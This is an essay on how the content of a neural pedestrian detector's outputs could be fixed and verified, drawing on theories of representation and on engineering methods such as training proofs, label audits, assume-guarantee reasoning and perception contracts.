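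PEDESTRIAN guides braking directly, so it is the sort of state Nanay has in mind. *Artifact Categorization and the Modal Theory of Artifact Function* (Nanay, 2013) extends the modal theory to artefacts. A car has no fitness, but we could substitute the purpose of not hitting people. A verifier could then use a simulator instead of an archive. Suppose 100 simulated people step into the road, 60 of them at marked crossings, and the car hits all of them if it never brakes. The car would hit nobody if PEDESTRIAN tracked people perfectly, and 40 people if it tracked marked crossings perfectly. Either kind of information would prevent some collisions, so the definition as it stands seems to allow both contents.

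The theory also depends on which possibilities count. If wiggling your ears killed approaching predators, it would help you survive, but this isn't what ears are for. Nanay explains that this possibility is too remote to count, and he accepts that the cutoff depends on what we want to explain. A verifier would have to make the same judgement about a network with random weights, which detects nobody now but could detect people after a week of training. Artiga concludes in *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions* that Nanay has not described the property scientists normally attribute when they say something has a function.

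Hundertmark (2023) presents a dilemma for theories of this kind in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*. They require the parts that produce or use a representation to be disposed to behave in certain ways, and whether the parts would behave that way depends on their surroundings. If the actual surroundings count, content is too easy to lose. A car's PEDESTRIAN output would stop meaning anything when the brakes failed, because information about people could no longer help. If only standard conditions count, something has to determine which conditions are standard. Hundertmark gives the example of a sugar cube wrapped in cling film, which is still soluble because the standard conditions for dissolving don't include cling film. He argues that the standard conditions for an organism's parts are those in which everything works as designed, and that design depends on history.

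The second option is much easier for an engineer than for a philosopher who wants to avoid appealing to history. The verifier can look up the standard conditions in the design documents, which might specify a clean lens and working brakes. But the documents are evidence of what the designers intended, and the weights don't contain that information.

In *Situated Neural Representations*, Gualtiero Piccinini (2022) defines the biological function of a trait or artefact as its stable contribution to the goals of organisms, which are to survive, develop, reproduce and help others. Organisms have to achieve these goals at least some of the time, or their kind will die out. An item that can't make the contribution still has the function if others of its type can. A verifier would therefore examine what the detectors in cars now on the road regularly do for people, which collision statistics might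 show.

Suppose, though, that a faulty update reaches every car overnight, and none of them can detect pedestrians in the morning. If we look only at the present, no detector of this type contributes anything, so none has the function and none is malfunctioning. Garson recounts in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* that Neander raised this objection against a related theory by Christopher Boorse, using the example of a disease that spreads through a population. Boorse replied that what is typical of a species is judged over a period that includes its past, perhaps over millennia. Garson concludes that this makes the theory historical. A defender could say that history only helps determine what counts as normal and isn't part of the definition of function, but the verifier would still need records from before the update. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Piccinini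 also allows the relevant population to extend into the past.

Piccinini thinks that data in a conventional computer have only derivative content, because programmers have to match the operations to what the data mean. A learning network develops its representations and operations together, which he considers a step towards content of its own. But he thinks the network would also need a body that acts in the world and feedback from those actions. A detector that learned from stored pictures has neither, so on his theory the verifier would again have to ask people what its output means.

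### What records can show

Under any of these theories, a verifier needs more than the weights to determine what an output means. But a manufacturer can keep far better records of a detector's history than anyone has of a beaver's ancestors.

| Record | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the pictures and labels | What the training program received | What was really in front of the camera |
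| Labelling guide | What annotators were supposed to mark | Whether they followed it |
| Loss and training code | What the weight updates rewarded | Which features the network came to use |
| Criterion for choosing a version, with the scores of rejected versions | What the chosen version did better | The function of anything all the versions did equally well |
| Release and withdrawal decisions | Why this version stayed on the road | Reasons that nobody wrote down |

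Even complete records might not determine a function. Winning (2020), in *Internal perspectivalism*, imagines mice whose hearing has become especially sensitive to the frequencies that a certain hawk makes. A mutation then produces hawks that are almost silent at those frequencies. If a mouse fails to hear one of these hawks, its hearing is malfunctioning if selection favoured its ears for detecting hawks, or predators in general, but not if selection favoured them for detecting noisy hawks. All three descriptions fit the mice's past, even though we know everything about it in this example.

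A verifier could face the same question if people started riding a new kind of electric unicycle and the detector missed them. The records might show that engineers chose the detector for detecting "people in the road", "people on foot" or "people who move at walking pace", descriptions that all picked out the same people during development. A sentence in the design documents could decide between these descriptions, but then the designers' intention would be settling what the history of selection couldn't. Winning's own solution is to look for a standard that the system itself enforces. A detector with frozen weights doesn't correct itself, so it is unlikely to have such a standard.

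### Proving that a network was trained as claimed

A manufacturer could also record one dataset and train on another. This is harder if it publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the data, the code and the starting weights before training begins. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the number. The manufacturer also logs the order in which training uses the pictures, and saves the weights at regular intervals. The verifier can later choose some of these intervals, repeat the training steps from the weights saved at the start of each, and check that the result matches the weights saved at the end.

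Suppose training takes a million steps and the manufacturer saves the weights every 1,000 steps, which makes 1,000 intervals. If the manufacturer cheated in 50 of them and the verifier replays 60 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is about 96 per cent. If it cheated in only one, the chance is 6 per cent, yet those 1,000 steps, if run on doctored pictures, might be enough to plant a hidden weakness.

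Replaying a calculation on a different machine can also give a slightly different result, because computers round their answers and different chips may add numbers in different orders. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences can grow over many steps. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small mismatches, which a dishonest manufacturer could exploit, or use software that forces every chip to add in the same order.

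If results are exactly reproducible, the verifier can avoid most of the work by having two independent firms run the training. If their final weights differ, a referee compares the weights they saved halfway through, then halfway through the half where they first disagree, and so on. About 20 comparisons will find the first disputed step among a million, and the referee reruns only that step. This works as long as at least one firm is honest.

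A third method uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The manufacturer proves that the weights resulted from running the stated program on the fingerprinted data, and the verifier can check the proof without seeing the pictures. The verifier doesn't need to replay the training or trust a second firm. But producing the proof typically takes far more computation than the training itself, which makes the method hard to apply to large networks.

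All three methods connect files to other files. Suppose one manufacturer photographs people in a street, another photographs wax figures in a replica of it, and the pictures happen to match pixel for pixel. With the same labels and settings, both would get the same weights and could give the same proof of training. But if what stood in front of the cameras helps to determine what training selected for, the two modules' outputs could differ in meaning. The argument from identical weights therefore also applies to a verifier with a perfect proof of training. To tell the two modules apart, the verifier would need evidence of where the pictures came from.

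A proof of one training run also doesn't give a verifier any information about other runs. The manufacturer may have trained 20 versions and kept the one that did best on an undisclosed test. On a theory that requires selection among competitors, that choice is part of the history that determines what the module's outputs mean.

### Auditing the labels

Someone has to check the labels separately, since a proof of training would be just as valid for wrong ones. Suppose a verifier draws 300 labels at random, compares each with its picture and finds no errors. If a fraction p of all the labels are wrong, the chance of this result is

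(1 − p)^300.

For p = 0.01, this is about 0.049. So if 1 per cent or more of the labels were wrong, a clean audit would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians would say that the error rate is below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. (Dividing 3 by the number of labels checked approximates this limit.) A set of 200,000 labels could still contain nearly 2,000 errors. If the verifier had found one error instead of none, the limit would rise to about 1.6 per cent.

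The calculation assumes that the checker is always right. A checker who misreads the labelling guide the same way the annotators did will find no errors, however many there are. Sampling existing labels also can't reveal a pedestrian nobody labelled, and published audits have found that missing labels are the most common error. To find those, the verifier has to pick pictures at random and search each one for people.

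A low overall error rate can hide a serious problem with a small group. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the labels are for people in wheelchairs, and every one of them is wrong. If all the other labels are right, an audit of 300 labels will find no errors about 22 per cent of the time. A verifier concerned with this group should sample its labels separately.

The audit shows even less about the network. Even if all 1,000 street pictures in the crossing example had correct labels, a network trained on them could still have learned to report a pedestrian at every crossing. Accurate labels make it more plausible that training rewarded agreement with the facts, but they don't show which feature the network uses or how many people it will miss.

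### Function, ability and truth

The argument from identical weights concerns only what an output means, and so what the module's function is. To work out that meaning, the verifier needs the records, an account of why people kept the system, and a theory for deriving the content from them. If the theories imply different contents, as they do for the cutout, more records may not help.

Weights and behaviour are, however, the right evidence for whether the module can perform its function. By the same arithmetic as in the label audit, if the detector finds all of 300 people in a random sample of daylight scenes, its miss rate in such scenes is below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The result holds equally for a swamp network, but it doesn't cover scenes at night. The verifier needs to know the function only to decide which scenes to test, and could instead choose them according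 to what the planner needs from the detector's outputs.

Neither records nor tests can show whether a particular output is true, because its truth also depends on what was on the road at that moment. The verifier needs independent evidence of what was there, from a witness or another sensor for example, and needs to know what the output meant. A laser scanner might confirm that something solid stood 20 metres ahead of the car. That would show the output was true if PEDESTRIAN meant "a solid object is there", but not if it meant "a person is there".

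## Can the planner's needs be written as a condition on perception?

A verifier who doesn't know what an output means can still work out what the planner needs from it. Millikan and Papineau also start from the planner's needs, since on their theories the content of PEDESTRIAN depends on what must hold for the planner's braking to succeed. Engineers derive such needs formally with assume-guarantee reasoning. This method is similar enough to the two theories that one might hope to determine an output's content from the safety proof.

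### How late can a report be?

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, starts braking half a second after a PEDESTRIAN message arrives, and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. It covers 7.5 metres before braking and 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 26.25 metres to stop. Someone is standing still in its path, and the camera can first see them from 40 metres away. The car covers the spare 13.75 metres in about 0.9 seconds, so the detector can fail to report the person for about that long without causing a collision.

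For a speed v, a braking delay τ, a deceleration a and a distance D at which the person becomes visible, the longest harmless silence is

t = (D − vτ − v²/2a) / v.

The table gives this time for D = 40 metres and a half-second braking delay.

| Speed | Dry road (a = 6 m/s²) | Wet road (a = 4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2.67 s | 2.25 s |
| 15 m/s | 0.92 s | 0.29 s |
| 18 m/s | 0.22 s | Cannot stop in time |
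| 20 m/s | Cannot stop in time | Cannot stop in time |

At 20 metres per second, even a perfect detector couldn't prevent the collision, because the car is going too fast for the distance its camera can see.

Now suppose the detector examines ten frames a second, and the planner keeps braking once it has started. At 15 metres per second on a dry road, the car stops in time even if the detector misses the person in the first nine frames, as long as it reports the person in the tenth. A tester who scored each frame separately would still record nine misses and one hit.

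The proportion of missed frames is therefore a poor guide to safety. Suppose two detectors each miss a person in 10 per cent of frames, on average. If the first detector's misses are independent, the chance that it misses someone ten times in a row is 1 in 10 billion. The second misses the same one person in ten in every frame, perhaps because of what they are wearing, so the car hits all of those people.

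The planner needs a message about any obstacle in the car's path to arrive before the car is within 26.25 metres of it. This condition applies to obstacles in general, so it covers a fallen tree but not a person who stays on the pavement. To cover people who might step into the road, the verifier has to assume a limit on how fast they move. The car takes 3 seconds to stop after the message arrives, so if nobody walks faster than 1.5 metres per second, the condition should include anyone within 4.5 metres of the path.

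False alarms don't violate the condition, so a module that constantly sent PEDESTRIAN would meet it, but the car would never move. The verifier therefore needs a second requirement, for example that the car reaches its destination. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) adds a "soft-requirement" of this sort to rule out always braking as a solution.

### The weakest assumption

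In assume-guarantee reasoning, the verifier splits the system into two parts. The first part, M, contains the components that are easy to model, here the planner and the car's mechanics, and the second contains the camera and the detector. The verifier looks for an assumption A about the second part that would let it prove a safety property P, such as "the car never hits anything". If the second part satisfies A, the whole system has P.

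Many assumptions would do. "The detector reports every obstacle as soon as it is visible" is enough, but it is stricter than necessary. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, define the weakest assumption as the one for which, whatever component N we connect to M,

M and N together satisfy P if and only if N satisfies A.

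So the weakest assumption rules out every component that would make the system unsafe, and no others.

The weakest assumption is slightly weaker than even the 26.25-metre condition. It also permits the false output at the cardboard cutout, which happened to save a child, because it matters only that the car stopped.

On Papineau's formula, an output means whatever condition ensures that the resulting behaviour achieves its end. The weakest assumption also comes from working backwards from success. This comparison is an extrapolation, since Păsăreanu and colleagues don't discuss theories of meaning, and the two ideas differ in important ways.

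The content of an output concerns the world at the time of that output, whereas an assumption covers the whole sequence of outputs, including the times when the module reports nothing. For example, a detector that first reports a person when they are 20 metres ahead violates the 26.25-metre condition, even though its output is true.

Another difference is that on Papineau's theory the end depends on why the braking system was kept, whereas the verifier can choose any property to prove. In this respect the engineers' method is closer to what Papineau calls success semantics, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1927. On that view, a belief is true in circumstances where the actions it leads to would satisfy the believer's desires, and no history of selection is necessary. In the engineers' method, the property the verifier writes down takes the place of the desire.

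### Working backwards from the edge of a taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried their method on an experimental system that steers aeroplanes along taxiways. A 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle from a picture of the taxiway. A controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

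To model this, the researchers divided both measurements into ranges. In the coarsest version, the plane is on the left, in the centre or on the right, and it is heading left, straight or right. That makes nine actual states and nine possible estimates. They first confirmed that the plane stays safe if every estimate is correct. They then let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong, and a program computed the weakest assumption as follows:

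1. It combines the models of the controller and the plane, and marks any violation of the safety property as an error.
2. It hides every step except changes in the plane's actual state and the network's estimates.
3. It works backwards from the errors, and also marks any state from which the plane can reach an error before the network has another chance to prevent it.
4. It groups together the states that the same sequence of visible steps could lead to. If one state in a group is an error, the whole group counts as an error.
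5. It adds the sequences that can't occur in the model, and places no restriction on them.
6. It removes the errors. The sequences that remain make up the weakest assumption.

Suppose the plane is on the right and heading right, so it has to turn left at once. The controller turns left for three of the nine estimates: "right, heading right", "right, heading straight" and "centre, heading right". All three are acceptable in this state, although only the first is correct.

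The network looks much better when its estimates are judged by whether they are acceptable rather than whether they are correct. From 11,108 images, the researchers estimated that when the plane is on the right and heading right, the network gives the correct position range 60.2 per cent of the time and the correct heading range 51.6 per cent of the time. If we treat these as independent, as their model does, the whole estimate is correct about 31 per cent of the time but acceptable about 74 per cent of the time.

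The controller responds to the three estimates in the same way, which is a reason to give them the same content, as it was for PEDESTRIAN and CYCLIST when a planner brakes identically for both. But their content seems much narrower than the weakest condition under which the resulting command is safe. In the coarse model, turning left avoids an immediate error in five of the nine states, so if that condition were the content, each estimate would mean only that the plane is in one of those five. The controller's function is to follow the centre line, which is more demanding than staying on the taxiway. Safety properties are often weaker than a system's function in this way, so a condition derived from a safety property will often be looser than the content.

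During operation, the system can't compare the estimates with the plane's actual state. The researchers therefore computed another assumption, about the estimates alone, for a monitor that stops the system when safety is no longer guaranteed. This assumption is stricter, and for some systems no component could satisfy it. For TaxiNet, with 303 possible estimates, the assumption had 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the model of the controller and the plane. Computing it took 82 seconds on a laptop.

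The modelled plane starts in the centre and heads straight, so it is safe as long as the controller keeps it going straight. A broken network that always output "centre, heading straight" would therefore satisfy the monitor's assumption without using the camera. This is possible only because the model contains no wind or bumps to push the plane off course. The example shows that an assumption that mentions only the estimates can't determine what they mean.

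The monitor also has a practical drawback. The probability of a violation approaches 1 as the plane taxis for longer, though it rises much more slowly with a more accurate network.

### Contracts between perception and control

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) works with continuous measurements instead of a few ranges. It begins with an invariant, a condition that guarantees safety, holds at the start, and still holds after every step if perception is perfect. A perception contract is a condition on pairs of true values and estimates. If a pair satisfies it, a system that acts on the estimate will preserve the invariant.

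An error's effect matters more than its size. A car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than a car near the edge.

Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, so they compute them:

1. They run the network on pictures for which they know the true values, and collect the estimates that preserve the invariant.
2. A learning program proposes a contract that includes all of these pairs.
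3. A constraint solver searches for a pair that satisfies the proposed contract but breaks the invariant.
4. If it finds one, the learning program has to exclude it and try again. If there is none, the contract is finished.

The solver sometimes returned only spurious counterexamples, caused by rounding and approximation. In those cases the researchers accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that this isn't strictly a proof.

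One of their contracts applies when a car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre of its lane and pointing slightly towards it. Let y be the true distance in metres and θ the true heading in radians, which is negative here. The network estimates d and ψ, which should equal −y and −θ. The contract is:

- If y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163, then y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415.
- Otherwise, θ + ψ < 0.132.

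Suppose y is 1 and θ is −0.12, and the network estimates the heading perfectly, so ψ is 0.12. If it overestimates the distance by 30 centimetres, d is −1.3. The first sum is then −0.3 and θ + ψ is 0, so the estimate satisfies the contract. If it underestimates the distance by 30 centimetres, d is −0.7 and the first sum is 0.3. But y + θ − ψ is only 0.76, so the estimate violates the contract. The contract treats these two errors of the same size differently, presumably because underestimating the distance from the centre makes the car steer back too gently.

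The underestimate might still be harmless. These contracts are sufficient for safety but may be stricter than necessary, because the full set of harmless pairs may be too complicated to write in the chosen logic. A violation is therefore a warning and doesn't prove that the car is in danger.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated electric vehicle, using 24,144 pictures divided into 40 regions by the car's position and heading. At speeds between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, every picture in 30 of the regions led to a safe response. With the richer of two sets of features, the program found a contract for each of these regions and also found contracts covering the safe pictures in the other 10. In later tests on 800 simulated drives, contracts of this type correctly classified 99.89 per cent of new pairs in the safe regions and 88.57 per cent in the others.

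These results depend on which invariant the researchers chose. The strictest required the car to get closer to an ideal position and heading at every step. Near the centre, even a tiny error can put the car's estimated position on the wrong side of the line, so the car steers the wrong way and breaks the invariant. At a constant speed, all the pictures were safe in only 22 of the 40 regions. That number rose to 30 when the researchers relaxed the invariant near the centre, although the network's estimates, and presumably their meaning, stayed the same.

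In one respect, though, a contract is closer to content than a record of what turned out well. In one picture, the car is in the rightmost of three lanes. The network detects only two lanes, so the car is estimated to be in the left lane and fails to steer right. This does no immediate harm at low speed, but at higher speed it breaks the invariant. The estimate is false at both speeds, and the contract is also violated at both, because a pair of true and estimated values satisfies it only if acting on the estimate would be safe in every state of the invariant with the same true values.

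### Why the brakes aren't part of the message

Braking saves a person only if the brakes work and the road isn't too slippery. If PEDESTRIAN means whatever has to hold for braking to succeed, it would seem to mean "a person is there, the brakes work and the road isn't too slippery". It would then be false whenever the brakes had failed, even with someone in plain view, and an investigator would have to count a brake failure as a perception error.

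The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this objection using the example of a frog, whose signal helps to feed it only if there is enough oxygen and gravity has roughly its usual strength. Several philosophers, including Shea, reply that a signal's content includes only conditions specific to that signal, meaning those that are neither required nor normally present when the signal is absent. A person in the road meets this test, because there is normally nobody there when the detector sends no signal. Working brakes fail it, as does a dry road in places where roads are normally dry, because these conditions are normally present whether or not the detector sends a signal.

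The test also helps with late reports. If the detector first reports someone 10 metres ahead when the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, braking can't prevent the collision. Success therefore also requires that nobody is already too close. But the road is normally empty, so this condition normally holds even when the detector reports nothing. It therefore isn't specific to the output, and the late report is still true.

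The test would give an absurd result for a different design. Suppose that, to save energy, the PEDESTRIAN message also switches on a pump that builds up pressure in the brakes. The car needs this pressure to stop, and the pressure is normally absent when there is no message. The pressure is then specific to the message, so according to the test, PEDESTRIAN would partly mean that the brakes are under pressure.

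Millikan seems to favour a different reply, which appeals to the limits of the producer's sensitivity, as she does with the crow near the frog. The light reaching the camera carries no information about the pump or the brakes, so neither the pressure nor the state of the brakes is part of the content. It is less clear whether the road being dry is part of the content, because a camera can pick up reflections from a wet road, and a detector's response could depend on them.

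Engineers sort the conditions by which part of the system they describe. Astorga and colleagues put the vehicle's dynamics and the state of the road into a model of the environment, while the perception contract mentions only true values and estimates. The model can account for a wet road by allowing the car to skid up to a certain amount, without describing the wetness exactly. Their safety theorem has separate premises for the environment and for perception. If the brakes fail in a way the model doesn't allow, the premise about the environment is false, but perception may still have met its contract. Papineau's specific functions assign failures to parts of a system in a similar way.

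Even after this sorting, the contract depends on the road, because it has to be strict enough for the worst road in the model. If the car in the braking example might slow by only 4 metres per second every second, the longest harmless silence falls from 0.92 to 0.29 seconds. Better tyres could lengthen it again. If the road is icy and the car slows by only 1.5 metres per second every second, it needs 82.5 metres to stop and will hit the person even if the detector reports them at once. On all these roads, the most plausible content of the output is still "a person is there", so the contract's requirements on perception can change with the car or the road without any change in what the output means.

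### From the condition to the camera

Miao and colleagues' perception contract specifies a set of outputs for each true state and has two requirements. *Correctness* requires that acting on any output in the set keeps the system within its invariant. *Conformance* requires that the module's actual output is always in the set. A verifier can prove correctness from models of the controller and the vehicle, but conformance depends on how the camera and network respond to real scenes.

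For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues say that formally proving this second part is infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. Astorga and colleagues agree that it can't be proved, since there is no formal specification of which images go with which true states. They recommend testing in places with extra sensors that can measure the true state.

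The test data need reference answers in the terms of the condition. For the braking example, someone has to record when each obstacle was in the car's path and how far away it was. Pedestrian labels aren't enough, because they leave out obstacles such as fallen trees. It also makes sense to count whole approaches rather than single frames, because a detector that misses someone in one frame is more likely to miss them in the next. As in the label audit, if a random sample of approaches contains no late reports, it puts an upper limit on the rate of late reports, but only for driving conditions like those in the test.

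*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark lighting, so an average over both could hide a serious problem at night. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, look for the range of environmental conditions in which a contract keeps a system stable. They apply their method to an automated landing system, using images from rendered simulations and Google Earth. The method is for surroundings that a finite number of parameters can describe, and the variety of things people wear is much harder to describe this way than the brightness of the light.

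Other researchers accept a probabilistic guarantee. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications*, use data to learn a set that contains the true value with high probability, and apply the method to a quadcopter. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) points out that perception contracts assume a bound on the accuracy of perception. It combines a probabilistic safety proof with a check in the environment where the system will operate.

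The alternative to test data is a model of the sensor. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, map states to images and bound the images that each uncertain state could produce. Verification tools designed for states can then handle a controller that works from images. They prove the method sound and demonstrate it on benchmark control problems. For a real car, somebody would still have to show that the camera produces only images within those bounds.

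Miao and colleagues instead try to correct perception errors while the car is driving. The car can't check an output against the contract directly, because it doesn't know the true state. But it can use the contract to work out which states might have produced the output, and act as if the most dangerous one were true. For example, if an output of 30 metres might come from any true distance between 24 and 33 metres, the car behaves as if the distance were 24. If the perception module conforms to the contract, the output makes it certain that the distance is within this range, so the output indicates, in Dretske's strict sense, that the distance is between 24 and 33 metres. Its content could still be "30 metres", which would be false if the true distance were 24.

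They learned these sets from data and tested the method in a simulator on 45 cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe. The method kept the car safe in 33 of them, and the corrected runs took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. They suggest that the other 12 may have failed because the sets didn't fully match what the perception module did.

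## Does an engineer need the theory if there is a written requirement?

A manufacturer can write down what it wants instead of deriving a condition from its planner. Suppose its specification requires a detector, in daylight, to report every person within 40 metres, within 0.3 seconds and with a position accurate to half a metre, and to report nobody where there is nobody. A tester who knows what was on the road can mark every report, and every absence of a report, as a pass or a failure. A report of a person at the cardboard cutout is a failure, whatever Millikan and Neander think about its content. The verdict would be the same for a swamp network, and it wouldn't change if a customer found a new use for the detector.

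If the requirement already defines error, an engineer seems to gain little by asking what the output really means. The requirement does rely on one decision about meaning, which is that "PEDESTRIAN, 20" reports a person 20 metres ahead and not 20 feet. But the engineers can stipulate that in a document too, without appealing to a history of selection.

### Content as a gloss

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan takes a similar view of content in brain science, which she explains with an adding machine. One mapping picks out the physical states that matter to how the machine works. Another interprets those states as numbers, so that when the states for 2 and 3 cause the state for 5, we can say the machine has added. Egan holds that the states and their effects are real, but she treats the interpretation of a brain state as being about something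 in the world as part of a "gloss", an informal description that scientists add for their own purposes.

Without the gloss, we still have what Egan calls the theory proper, which includes the calculation the system performs, the structures and processes that carry it out, and facts about which internal states reliably occur with which things in the normal environment. She thinks this is enough to explain a system's successes and occasional failures. For the detector, it would include the weights, the program, and the fact that PEDESTRIAN usually occurs when a person is ahead but sometimes occurs at dusk when a post is ahead. We can then explain why the car stopped at the post without calling the output false.

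The gloss is still useful. According to Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, it lets scientists sort a mechanism's runs into accurate and mistaken ones. It can also stand in for a mechanism that nobody has worked out yet, as when a vision scientist calls a structure EDGE before knowing how the brain computes it. The right gloss depends on what we want to explain. "Fly" suits an account of the frog's place in its environment, while "small dark moving thing" suits an account of how its eyes work. By the same reasoning, Millikan's and Neander's readings of the output at the cutout needn't conflict, because they suit different purposes.

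Critics doubt that we can separate the theory from the gloss so neatly. A commenter on the precis objected that we can't tell which correlations matter unless we already think of the frog as catching prey. Egan replied that scientists do describe what they want to explain in such terms, but that the explanation itself needn't use them. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies question Egan's combination of real states with pragmatic contents. Her *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies* rejects their charge that the gloss is just a way to avoid explaining meaning in natural terms. She says she uses it because scientists' interests help to determine which contents they assign. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues that content is part of the theory in at least some areas of the science.

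Shea thinks content adds something to a purely causal description. A person walking towards the camera and a person kneeling with their back to it produce very different pixels, but both can cause the same message. If we followed each pattern of pixels through the network separately, we would miss what the patterns have in common, that a person was there. Shea contrasts such cases with a rifle, where saying that the movement of the firing pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger would only relabel one step in a causal chain.

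Egan could answer that her theory proper already includes correlations with distant things like people. Shea says that someone who accepts the patterns he describes, and objects only to calling them representations, has conceded everything he needs. Egan and Shea still disagree about whether content depends on the theorist. Shea thinks it doesn't, because the context in which a system operates is a property of the system and helps to fix its content. An engineer with a written requirement can leave this unsettled, because whoever wrote the requirement has already chosen "person" as the content.

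### Three things "represent" can mean

Engineers often ask whether a network "represents" something, and they may mean different things by the word. Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers use it. Suppose a detector never reports people in wheelchairs, and the engineers want to know whether one of its hidden layers represents such people.

- **Information.** A state represents whatever it carries information about. If the layer's activity differs when someone in a wheelchair is in view, it represents them. There is no room for error at this level.
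- **Usable information.** The information must also be relevant to a task or in a format that another part of the system could use. Researchers often test the format with a simple probe. If the probe finds 95 of 100 people in wheelchairs, the layer represents them, and the 5 misses may count as misrepresentations.
- **Used information.** The state must actually affect what the system does. If changing this activity never changes the output, the layer doesn't represent people in wheelchairs. Researchers find misrepresentations at this level by tracing a mistake back to the state that caused it.

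The answers help engineers decide how to repair the detector. If the information is usable but unused, retraining the last layer may be enough. If a simple probe can't find the information, they will probably have to change the earlier layers too. They don't have to decide which level is *real* representation, a question that Baker and colleagues think matters less in scientific explanation because each level suits different research.

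We can't identify errors at the higher levels without assuming something about what the system is supposed to achieve. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a brain area responds the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. Its response to an outlet is a mistake only if we assume that the task is to recognise people. A teleosemanticist would get this assumption from a history of selection, but a written requirement can supply it just as well.

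### Is a detector different from a thermostat?

A requirement can also apply to devices that hardly seem to represent anything. Many garage doors stop closing when something blocks a beam of light across the doorway. The manufacturer could require the door to stop for every person in the way and for nothing else. A door that stops for a falling leaf fails this requirement, but we needn't say that the beam mistook the leaf for a person.

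The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that teleosemantics is too liberal because, as Shea reports the objection, it attributes content to systems so simple that content explains nothing about them. A thermostat's sensor, for example, has the function of controlling the heating according to room temperature. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, a simple version of the theory might imply that the thermostat misrepresents the room as warm.

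Burge thinks that only psychological systems genuinely represent anything. He holds that perception involves constancies, in which many different sensory inputs produce the same state. The detector seems to have something similar, since it can send the same message about a person in sunlight and in shade. But Burge wouldn't count this as a constancy unless the detector's states already had genuine conditions of accuracy, so the comparison can't show that the detector represents anything.

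Shea replies that his version excludes many simple systems, because they don't achieve anything robustly enough to have task functions. A plant that closes its flowers at night because the temperature drops has no representations on his theory, but a plant that responds to both temperature and light could have them. By the same reasoning, the garage beam doesn't represent anything. A thermostat that senses sunlight and heat and controls a radiator and an air vent arguably does, although Shea admits that saying so adds little or no explanation to a description of the mechanism.

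At the other extreme, he mentions a computer-guided missile, whose behaviour may be practically impossible to explain without saying what it represents. A pedestrian detector seems closer to the missile. "Anything that blocks the light" is a nearly complete description of what stops the garage door, but nobody could list all the pixel patterns that trigger PEDESTRIAN. So although Shea's more elaborate thermostat and the detector both have content, content is much more useful for explaining the detector. This is a good answer to the complaint that content explains nothing, though a second sensor seems a small difference between a device that has content and one that has none.

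A stricter notion of representation would group the detector with the thermostat. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, is concerned with states whose errors count as failures within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. A detector with frozen weights doesn't correct itself, so it probably has no such states. A car that withdrew a report when its laser scanner found nothing at the reported location might come closer to having them. Wu allows that weaker notions are legitimate for other purposes.

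### Where the requirement runs out

It isn't always clear how to apply the ordinary words in a requirement. Suppose a detector must report every person within 40 metres of a car. A tester finds 1,000 people in that range, 150 of whom are in buses and other vehicles. The detector reports 840 of the 850 people outside vehicles and nobody inside one. It has missed 16 per cent of people if "every person" includes those in vehicles, and about 1.2 per cent if it doesn't.

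A theory based on selection favours the second reading, because braking for the passengers of a passing bus never saved anyone. But the engineers could reach the same conclusion by asking why they wrote the requirement. If a humanoid robot walks into the road, the theory may be no more help than it was with the deer. The manufacturer would have to decide what it wants and rewrite the requirement.

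The theory seems more useful for hidden features, since engineers rarely write requirements for them. Suppose a detector misses people in long coats, and the engineers trace the problem to some hidden units that are active only when legs are visible. If the units' function is to register legs, they worked properly and the later layers gave them too much weight, but if their function is to register people, the units themselves failed.

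The engineers would probably do the same thing in either case, though. They would retrain the network on more pictures of people in long coats, then intervene on the units to see whether the output still depended on visible legs. For this, they need to know what the units respond to and what they affect, which is part of Egan's theory proper. Calling them "leg units" helps the engineers keep track of what is going on, but Egan treats that as one function of the gloss.

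The history of selection is more useful when a detector fails in conditions the specification doesn't cover. Suppose two versions meet the daylight requirement, but there is no requirement for dusk. The manufacturer tests both at dusk on 100 people and 100 roadside posts.

| | People reported | Posts reported as people |
|---|---|---|
| Version 8 | 90 | 60 |
| Version 9 | 55 | 5 |

The manufacturer releases version 9 because drivers have complained about needless stops. A year later, an investigator who has only the specification and the weights can discover that this version misses people at dusk, but not why the manufacturer chose it. From the release records, the investigator could learn the reason and get ideas about where else to look for failures, such as with people who stand still in poor light and so look rather like posts.

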